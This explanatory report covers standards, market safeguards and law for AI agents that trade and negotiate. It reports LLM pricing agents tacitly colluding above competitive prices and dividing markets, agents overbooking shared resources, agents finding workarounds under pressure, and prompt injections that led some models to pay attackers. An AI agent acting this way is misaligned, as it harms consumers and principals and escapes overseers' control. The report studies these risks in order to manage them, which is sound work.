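ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, put their draft standards to a vote of national standards bodies. Their joint standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. Certification covers the company's internal processes, so it shows little about how the company's agents treat outsiders.

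The US government has chosen to coordinate work on standards and leave most of the drafting to industry. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on 17 February, has three strands: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on its identity paper by 2 April. The second request led to the ten identity tenets of October, which no company has to follow.

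### From proposal to adoption

A small change to MCP's login rules illustrates how a standard develops. Before using a protected tool, an agent must find out which service grants access to it. The IETF had published a general method for this, RFC 9728, in April 2025, nearly nine years after the first draft. Under it, a server that refuses a request can include a pointer to this information, or the client can look for the information at a standard address. MCP had required servers to include the pointer, which caused trouble for operators who could not easily add one.

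According to the Model Context Protocol project's list of proposals, SEP-985, which brought MCP into line with the IETF method, was filed on 16 July 2025. Such proposals start as public posts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Maintainers review them and look for a sponsor, and the core maintainers then vote. The Model Context Protocol (2025) release notes of 25 November list SEP-985 among the adopted changes, a little over four months after it was filed. Adoption was quick partly because the IETF had already done the time-consuming work on the method.

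Developers then have to build each change into their software. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, but its JavaScript toolkit did not reach a full 1.0 release until 22 July, according to Ghumare. Older versions stay in use, and an A2A request without a version number is treated as version 0.3. A safety rule added to either protocol would therefore protect users only if their counterparties had upgraded, unless the users refused to deal with those that had not.

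### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Market necessity is the route with the most evidence for agents. A company that ignores a protocol must build a separate connection for every partner. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's toolkits in December 2025, and the figure rose to nearly half a billion by July 2026. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures overstate the number of users. The companies that have built A2A into their products are firmer evidence. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that the Chinese phone maker Huawei requires A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, so an app developer who wants to reach Huawei's users has little choice but to support it.

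Large customers can also write a standard into their contracts. US federal agencies must buy cryptographic products that meet NIST's FIPS 140 standard, so suppliers who want government business have their products tested against it. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, which gives no count, buyers increasingly ask for MCP compliance in their invitations to bid. They do this mainly to avoid depending on one supplier, but they could also demand logs or a complaints procedure.

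Legislators can give a standard legal effect without making it compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. A company may prove compliance in another way, but following the standard is usually safer. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them. Neither MCP nor A2A is an officially recognised European standard.

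Finally, a court may use a standard to judge whether a defendant took reasonable care. The Mondaq commentary predicts that claimants will cite NIST's guidance on agents for this purpose, but it cites no ruling in which a court has used the guidance this way. Compliance would not guarantee a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may take less care than prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a deployer that fully complied with A2A could still be negligent if it gave its agent no spending limit.

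### Congestion control

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson described the cause and a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Overloaded network equipment was discarding packets of data, and computers responded by sending them again, which added to the load. Jacobson had each sender limit the number of packets it had in transit, *W*, and adjust that limit according to what happened:

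- after a round trip with no loss, *W* becomes *W* + 1
- after a loss, *W* becomes *W*/2

The rule also evens out senders' shares of a link. If one sender has 12 packets in transit and another has 4, a loss that affects both cuts them to 6 and 2. The gap falls from 8 to 4 and stays there while both add one packet at a time, until the next loss halves it again. But a sender that does not slow down keeps its 12 packets and can take the capacity the other gives up.

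The remedy spread even though the IETF could not fine anyone who ignored it. The developers of Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, included it in 1988, and the IETF required it for internet hosts the following year. Senders benefited from cooperating partly because a sender that flooded a link lost its own packets as well. Just as important, a handful of operating-system makers chose the default for millions of users, who would have had to rewrite part of their system to gain a little speed. Evasion did occur where it was easy. Web browsers opened several connections at once and so took a larger share of capacity. By 1999, Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall were arguing that network equipment should restrict traffic that did not slow down during congestion.

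Agents meet the first condition only in some settings. An agent that floods a seller's server with requests gets errors and slow replies, so it gains by backing off. But when an agent reserves more appointments than it needs, each reservation helps its own principal while other people wait, and the agent gets no signal to stop, as it would from a lost packet.

Defaults are also weaker for agents. A few developers supply the models behind many agents and could train them to behave considerately, much as operating-system makers set the default for networks. But a deployer can override a model's trained behavior with a sentence of instructions, and an agent pushed to succeed may find its own workaround, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Congestion control is therefore a good model for rules about traffic, which a server can help enforce using the request labels that MCP now requires. It is much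 less useful for rules about honesty or overbooking.

### The distrust of Symantec

When a browser shows that a connection to a website is secure, it relies on a certificate authority, a company that has checked who controls the site's address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2015, the security company Symantec accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid website certificates. That year its staff issued test certificates for Google's addresses without permission, so Google required Symantec to record its new certificates in public logs.

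In March 2017, the team behind Google's Chrome browser announced that an inquiry into 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. The team accused Symantec of failing to supervise the outside firms it allowed to issue them. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and said that only the 127 were wrongly issued and that they had harmed nobody. Google still went ahead with a plan to stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted a similar plan. That August, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Chrome began to reject the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest of those issued under Symantec's old system that October.

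No court or regulator ordered any of this. Browser makers and certificate authorities had agreed minimum rules in an industry forum, but browser makers could impose the penalty because they controlled their own lists of trusted authorities. Certificate authorities had reason to comply because a certificate that browsers reject is worthless. The public logs made breaches visible, and websites could buy replacements elsewhere. Even so, the browser makers had to move slowly to avoid cutting users off from legitimate sites. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still used the affected certificates.

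An issuer of agent identifiers would be in much the same position as Symantec if the major platforms all refused credentials from issuers they distrusted. The comparison fits the agents themselves less well. A2A has no standard registry, so an agent removed from one catalogue can still deal with clients that never consult it. Anyone can inspect a publicly logged certificate, but a negotiation between two agents usually leaves only private records. It is also harder to judge whether an agent dealt unfairly than whether a certificate authority followed its issuing rules.

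The gatekeepers may also have conflicts of interest. Google launched its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it announced its plans for Symantec. Cloud companies that host other firms' agents also sell their own, so they could profit from excluding a rival on safety grounds. Publishing the evidence and allowing appeals would make such decisions easier to trust, though appeals would also delay the removal of dangerous agents.

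### Should standards come first?

Those who favor starting with standards can point to how quickly they develop. A2A went from first release to a stable version in eleven months, and MCP's maintainers changed a login rule in four months, while legislation often takes years. The people who write protocols also know the technology well. MCP's July release fixed a flaw that few legislators would have found, which could have let an attacker confuse two login services. Standards can also cross borders without a treaty. The Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent, for example, use a protocol that Google designed.

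Critics reply that large firms dominate the process. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members at its launch, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*, and the foundation's board chair works for AWS. Outsiders may also gain little from a formally open process. Obot's *MCP Is Growing Up* reports that since March 2026, proposals that match the maintainers' four priorities have received faster review, while others need stronger justification. Obot sells MCP software, so it has a commercial interest in the project, but the rule it describes would apply to anyone proposing a change.

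Defenders answer that the structure prevents any one company from taking over. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal gives this as the reason for choosing individual membership, and the Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer matters alone. Rivals also have good reason to block one another's attempts to gain an advantage, and the protocols' open licences let dissatisfied users start their own version. These safeguards work best against a single dominant firm and offer less protection where members' interests coincide, for example if none wants to pay for a system that compensates outsiders.

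Affected people are mostly absent from these discussions. The Agentic AI Foundation describes its purpose as advancing "the public interest", but MCP's steering group has no representative for a customer whose agent overpays, or for a patient who cannot get an appointment because agents have reserved them all. Anyone may file a proposal, but few consumers could write one. Their absence matters little for a technical rule about logins, but much more for a decision about which records an agent must keep. Governments can pay for representation. The EU funds groups that speak for consumers and workers in its formal standards bodies, and NIST planned sessions to hear from health care, finance and education, though neither arrangement gives the public a vote on MCP or A2A.

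Better protocols may also add to the problem they are meant to manage. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely link their agents to outsiders' agents on purpose, and the cost of building each connection is one likely reason. Building a connection also gives a company an occasion to check its partner and agree who will pay if something goes wrong. A2A lets agents find each other and begin work without a custom-built connection, which may remove that occasion.

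The usual answer is that agents will interact anyway, through websites and customer-service systems designed for people. A shared protocol at least gives each task a number and creates a place to attach checks, but most of those checks are optional for now. Ghumare notes that a request can pass from an A2A agent to several MCP servers while each layer keeps separate records. After a failure, an investigator would have to ask each company for its records, and neither protocol requires the companies to provide them.

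## Trading venues and agent marketplaces

Protocols leave many checks optional, but the operator of a trading venue can make them a condition of entry. Stock and futures exchanges have done so for decades, and many of the orders they receive come from automated systems belonging to rival firms. Most of these systems are far simpler than agents built on language models, but they react to one another faster than people can follow. In 2010 they took part in a collapse in prices that no firm had planned.

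### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

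At 2.32 pm, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The rule may have looked cautious, since high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

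The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. At about 2.41 pm they began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. The joint report compared this to passing a hot potato. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume in that time, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

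This reselling made the fund manager's algorithm sell faster. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for instance, it would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts around, its target would rise to 9,000 even though no new buyers had arrived.

By 2.45 pm, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, because the next orders would have pushed the price past a set limit. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes while the price rose, so its orders alone cannot explain the fall.

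The pause covered only one market. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner described how traders who profit from price differences between venues had spread the disruption within minutes. Many firms' systems for trading individual shares shut down when prices moved too far. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices, and a few shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by over 60 per cent from those moments earlier.

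Even with a record of every order, investigators took years to find one possible contributor to the 2010 flash crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

### The safeguards now in force

US regulators responded with market-wide trading halts, price limits for individual stocks, and checks on orders before they reach an exchange. The EU focused more on the algorithms themselves, in rules that took effect in 2018.

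| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 pm or later |
| US market-wide closure | The fall reaches 20 per cent | Trading ends for the day |
| US price bands | A share reaches a set distance from its average price over the past five minutes, typically 5 per cent for large companies | Exchanges refuse trades beyond the band, and pause the share for five minutes if it stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
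| US market access rule | An order exceeds a preset credit limit or looks like a mistake | The broker must block it before it reaches an exchange |
| EU kill switch | An algorithm malfunctions | The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately |

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It makes brokers responsible for the orders they send, including those that come directly from a customer's computer. A broker must itself control the checks on these orders, and its chief executive must certify the checks every year.

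Such checks can be formally in place and still fail, as happened at Knight Capital, a large US broker. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new trading software that was meant to run on eight servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one. The new software reused a setting that switched on an abandoned program still stored on that server. The program sent orders without checking whether earlier ones had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

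Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but nothing connected the limit to a control that could stop the orders. Its systems also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. A deployer could repeat the first mistake by writing a spending limit into an agent's instructions without enforcing it in the payment system.

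EU firms must test a trading algorithm before using it and review their systems every year. Exchanges must provide a testing environment and be able to cancel a member's orders themselves. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it already has much of the information an agent identifier is meant to provide.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, and a trading error in London tested them in May 2022. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let through the other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, and share prices briefly fell across Europe.

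### Whether halts calm a market

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price fall reflects real news, and gives buyers time to enter the market. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this "magnet effect" in 1994.

China seems to have experienced the effect in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in a major share index and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. Because the two thresholds were close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. On 7 January, the index fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent within minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, four days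 after introducing them.

The US experience was better. Trading halted at the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no sign of a magnet effect. But its members helped to run the system they were judging, and four halts are a small sample. Prices also kept falling after some of the halts, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12 per cent down.

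Pauses in single shares are common enough to compare statistically. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared paused shares with similar ones and found that a pause helped the market settle on a new price, but that trading afterwards was more volatile and more expensive. Pauses can also disrupt related markets. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

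The evidence supports using trading halts to interrupt a malfunction or a sudden loss of buyers. They are less useful when prices are falling for good reason, and a badly placed threshold can speed up the fall.

### Semi-permeable marketplaces

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed marketplaces for AI agents that borrow many of these safeguards. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), they use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. They describe such an economy by its permeability, meaning how much events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by default, as companies connect agents to ordinary bank accounts and shops. A crash in these markets could then quickly affect people.

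Their alternative is a market with controlled openings to the outside economy. For example, agents might pay one another in a special currency, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. Losses inside the market would then spread less easily, but agents would still need an opening to buy anything outside it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, calls this tension the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it affects the world, but every channel through which it does so is also a route for harm. The paper proposes that people verify important outputs, but acknowledges that agents could produce more than human reviewers can handle.

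The second paper aims to do more than prevent bad trades. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that people routinely do) will first appear in a network of specialised agents that no one has tested as a whole. Market rules would then be a way to control the network's abilities. This scenario is speculative, but most of the proposed rules would be useful even if it never happens.

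One proposal is a tiered circuit breaker. At the first signs of trouble, such as a jump in the number of transactions or one group gaining control of a scarce resource, the operator would slow down particular agents or raise their transaction costs. If the trouble spread, the operator could pause all non-essential activity until someone identified the cause. Acting locally would avoid some of the cost of closing a whole market, but slowing one part could push activity into another.

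Automated overseers would enforce simple rules and flag anomalies. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a second automated level that could freeze an account or transaction while it collected evidence, with people deciding the hardest cases. The paper also proposes withholding details of the monitoring from the agents so that they could not plan around it. This secrecy might weaken a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt, but it would also make it harder for a principal to challenge a freeze.

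Reputation would help buyers choose between sellers. A marketplace could sign a record of a seller's completed deals, and the seller's agent could show that record elsewhere. As with agent identifiers, buyers would have to trust the marketplace that issued the record, and each record would need a link to a verified owner.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about unequal agents. Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so people who can afford them could gain at others' expense many times a day. One proposed remedy is to give every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time, with the aim that nobody would prefer what another user ended up with. But they acknowledge that a better agent might still bid more skilfully with the same budget.

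### Stakes and charges

Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would deposit a stake. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. This would give the principal of a short-lived agent something to lose.

How large must the stake be? Suppose cheating brings in a gain *g*, which the cheat keeps, and the overseer catches it with probability *p*. A stake *S* deters a purely self-interested principal when

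*p* × *S* > *g*.

If a seller could gain $300 by cheating and the overseer catches one case in five, the seller's deposit must exceed $1,500 to deter cheating. If the overseer wrongly condemned 1 per cent of honest work, an honest seller with a $1,500 deposit would lose $15 per task on average. Large deposits would also favour companies with cash to spare.

Stakes do little about emergent harm, because an overseer may find that no agent acted maliciously or negligently. When agents overbook appointments, for instance, customers wait but no agent loses its stake. A charge on each reservation would work better, because it applies regardless of fault.

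*Distributional AGI Safety* illustrates such a charge with a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, at almost no cost to itself. The operator would therefore compare each new entry with existing verified entries and charge more the closer the match. An entry that was 95 per cent redundant would incur a high fee, while a new, verifiable one would incur a low fee.

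The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would set the fee at

*fee* = *r* × *h*,

where *r* is the redundant share of the entry and *h* is the cost that a fully redundant entry imposes on other users. Say that *h* is 2 cents, and that an agent gains half a cent from each entry because its products appear in more searches. Without a fee, it gains $5 by adding 1,000 entries. If they are 95 per cent redundant, they cost other users $19. A fee of $19 turns the agent's gain into a $14 loss, so it has no reason to add them. If the entries are only 10 per cent redundant, the fee is $2 and the agent still gains $3 by adding them. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others.

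The harm is hard to measure. An agent could reword a copied entry enough to evade the comparison, and a false but original claim might cost very little to add if nobody checked it. Repetition can also be useful. A second customer's report of a failed delivery repeats the first but makes it more believable. The paper accepts that repetition is sometimes desirable and that each use would need its own measure of value.

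It also suggests a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage floods of offers and requests. This tax is easier to calculate because it does not depend on the content of the interaction, but that also means it falls as heavily on useful requests as on spam.

Careful checks may also make an agent slower and more expensive than a careless rival, and customers who cannot tell the two apart will choose the cheaper one. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes certificates that would let safer agents charge more. Neither paper tests its marketplace on real agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots on limited problems, such as managing a campus's energy use.

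### What happens when AI agents trade

A few simulations offer early evidence on individual rules. A September 2026 Harvard Business Review article described one in which AI agents represented companies looking for business partners. The researchers varied how much commercial information companies disclosed, how much authority the agents had, whether they could see each other's reputations, and how rigid a procedure they had to follow.

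Disclosure was the only measure that helped consistently. Greater authority helped mostly when agents had to move from assessing a deal to agreeing to it. Visible reputations made agents more likely to approach a partner and rate the opportunity as viable. The rigid procedure was meant to increase progress but reduced it in the early and middle stages.

That finding is a reason for caution about scripting every exchange, but making more deals does not always mean making better ones. A procedure that stopped agents from pursuing unsuitable partners would also reduce progress on this measure. The result also does not count against lighter kinds of structure, such as the compulsory form that would have saved the Sydney booking, which requires a few facts and leaves the rest of the conversation free.

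Disclosure has a limit too, because the information that helps an agent find a good deal can also help it demand a larger share. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) treats this as a design problem for markets where agents bargain. A person deciding alone can always ignore extra information, but in a negotiation the information also changes what the other side does. If a seller's agent learns that the school can spend $15,000 on laptops, it has little reason to offer them for $14,200. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the school's agent prove it can afford the price without revealing its budget.

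*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) describes a larger test market that Microsoft researchers built. Agents for 100 simulated customers searched for restaurants or home-improvement firms, exchanged messages with agents for 300 businesses, received offers and paid. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Customers ended up worse off when the search tool returned more businesses.

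All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Sellers in such a market would compete on speed, much as high-frequency traders do. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that stock exchanges address this problem by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together. An agent marketplace could likewise hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, which no individual customer's agent could arrange.

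Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate customers' agents with false credentials or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the attackers when targeted with prompt injections. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may be out of date. The differences still matter to a marketplace operator, which must either protect the agents that are easiest to manipulate or refuse them entry.

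### The power to exclude: Amazon and Perplexity

Bans and forfeited stakes work only if an operator can keep agents out, and US courts are now deciding how far that power extends. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, claiming it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

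An earlier ruling favoured Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform could revoke another company's access even when users had shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court put her order on hold within days.

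On 4 August, the same appeals court overturned the order. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the judges' conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". They therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left other kinds of liability open, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. On 10 September, it refused to reconsider the ruling.

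Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from the company's own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violated the conditions its customers had accepted. This approach puts the pressure on customers, who could lose their accounts.

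On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If liability depends on how each version of an assistant connects to a shop, a developer may be able to redesign the assistant to weaken a marketplace's legal power to exclude it.

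Amazon argues that an outside agent should operate openly and accept a shop's decision not to take part, as a food-delivery app should with a restaurant. It told reporters that Meta's assistant Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords. The argument for control is serious, because an operator that cannot recognise or refuse an agent can hardly police fraud or enforce a spending limit.

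Perplexity replies that customers should be free to choose who shops for them. It also says that Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has a further interest because it runs its own shopping agent. The security concerns may still be real. If every agent, including Amazon's, had to meet the same published security requirements, it would be easier to tell whether a restriction served security or self-interest.

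### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

Stock prices are public, so a circuit breaker needs little more than an index and a threshold. An agent marketplace may handle hotel rooms, legal research and repairs, with different terms for each customer, so an average price would be of little use. If agents reserve too many appointments, the price may not change. An operator could count unused bookings, but it would need a separate measure for each kind of harm. Total transactions would be a poor substitute for these measures because they rise before holidays as well as during malfunctions.

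A pause also does more harm in some markets than in others. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a halt could stop a hospital's agent from ordering medicine. The proposed exemption for essential activity helps only if the operator can recognise such activity, and every agent would have reason to claim the exemption. Bad trades are also harder to undo in an agent marketplace. Exchanges could cancel the penny trades of 2010 because the shares existed as entries in shared records, but a marketplace can't recall a confidential message or a parcel that someone has already opened.

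Agents can leave a marketplace more easily than share trading can leave a country's exchanges. US trading halts apply to every stock exchange in the country at once, so traders cannot avoid them by switching exchanges. Even so, trading moves abroad when the difference in rules is large enough. Steven Umlauf's 1993 study showed that about 60 per cent of trading in Sweden's most active shares moved to London after the country doubled its tax on share trading in 1986. Agents that dislike a marketplace's charges do not need to find another one, because A2A lets them deal with each other directly. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single actor controls permeability, and a carefully insulated market achieves little if most business takes place elsewhere.

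Marketplaces can respond by offering something agents lose when they leave, such as customers, guaranteed payment or a record of good conduct. This works best where one marketplace has most of the customers, which is also where its operator has the most power to favour itself.

Exchanges have commercial interests as well, but US law limits how they pursue them. They must submit rule changes to the SEC and may not unfairly discriminate between brokers or their customers. An online shop that sets terms for visiting agents has no equivalent supervisor. It can write the rules, judge breaches, collect the charges and compete with the agents it excludes, subject mainly to contract and competition law.

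## Competition law and collusion between pricing agents

Competition law forbids sellers to agree on prices, but it usually allows them to keep prices high without an agreement. The two agents in the earlier example, which kept matching each other's one-dollar increases, would probably not violate it. Many economists thought such tacit collusion rarely lasted outside markets with very few sellers. Experiments since 2020 suggest that pricing software can sustain it without being told to.

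### When it pays to hold back

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. Each chooses how many units to sell, the price is 100 minus the total sold, and production costs nothing. Economists call this a Cournot market. If the sellers choose quantities *a* and *b*, the first earns *a* × (100 − *a* − *b*), which is highest when *a* = (100 − *b*)/2. Likewise, the second earns the most when *b* = (100 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each seller sells 33.3 units, and then neither can earn more by changing its quantity alone.

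A single owner of both firms would instead sell 50 units in total, at a price of 50. The two sellers can match this outcome by selling 25 each, but then either one could earn more by selling 37.5 while the other still sells 25.

| | Units sold | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 each | 33.3 | 1,111 each |
| Both hold back | 25 each | 50 | 1,250 each |
| One breaks ranks | 37.5 against 25 | 37.5 | 1,406 against 938 |

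In a single encounter, breaking ranks pays. If the sellers meet every period, however, the injured seller can respond by competing from then on. The cheat gains 156 once and loses 139 in every later period. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar due next period. The later losses are then worth 139 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so holding back pays if

139 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 156.

With unrounded figures, this gives *δ* ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53, which requires very little patience. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, impatience alone would end the arrangement only if the sellers kept their output unchanged for more than six years at a time. Agents that change prices every hour easily meet the condition.

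A penalty removes the gain from colluding only if its expected cost to each seller is at least 139 per period. If an authority punishes one colluding period in ten, each seller's fine for that period must be about 1,390. Buyers lose 972 per period, three and a half times the two sellers' combined gain. But tacit collusion is usually legal, so sellers who collude this way usually face no expected penalty.

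The arithmetic shows that collusion can last once it has begun, but not how sellers who never communicate would start colluding.

### Experiments with pricing software

The first widely cited evidence came from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020). It simulated a market in which sellers set prices rather than quantities, using Q-learning programs. These programs start with no information about the market, try many prices and gradually come to favour the most profitable ones. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other followed, and both returned to high prices over several periods. This response works much like the threat that sustains collusion in the Cournot market.

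Sceptics doubted that businesses would use such programs, which needed hundreds of thousands of practice rounds and were easy for competitors to exploit. The result also depended on the programs' design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that outcomes changed substantially when designers built in the fact that lower prices bring more sales.

Language models do not need such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes from one period to the next. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also software. The agents could not exchange messages.

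The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the sales-focused version. They were higher with the profit-focused version, and some exceeded 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose.

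To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The theory also predicts that impatient sellers collude less, but telling agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed prices.

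The result has held in other models. When the team repeated the profit-focused test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive level. A 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

Collusion has not appeared in every setting. In simulated auctions, agents kept 11.5 per cent of an item's value as profit when reminded that lower winning bids bring higher profits, but when reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and kept only 0.6 per cent. The original pricing result also came from one model, because the four others tested could not find the best price even without a competitor.

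Real sellers also differ more than the simulated ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier studies for typically assuming identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Fish and colleagues tested one such difference by pairing an agent told to focus on profit with one told to focus on sales. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the sales-focused agent charged less than its competitor and earned more. The seller that earned less would have reason to rewrite its agent's instructions, which might gradually push prices down.

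Agents can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents in a Cournot market with several products divided the products among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) later used this setting to test a governance graph as a remedy.

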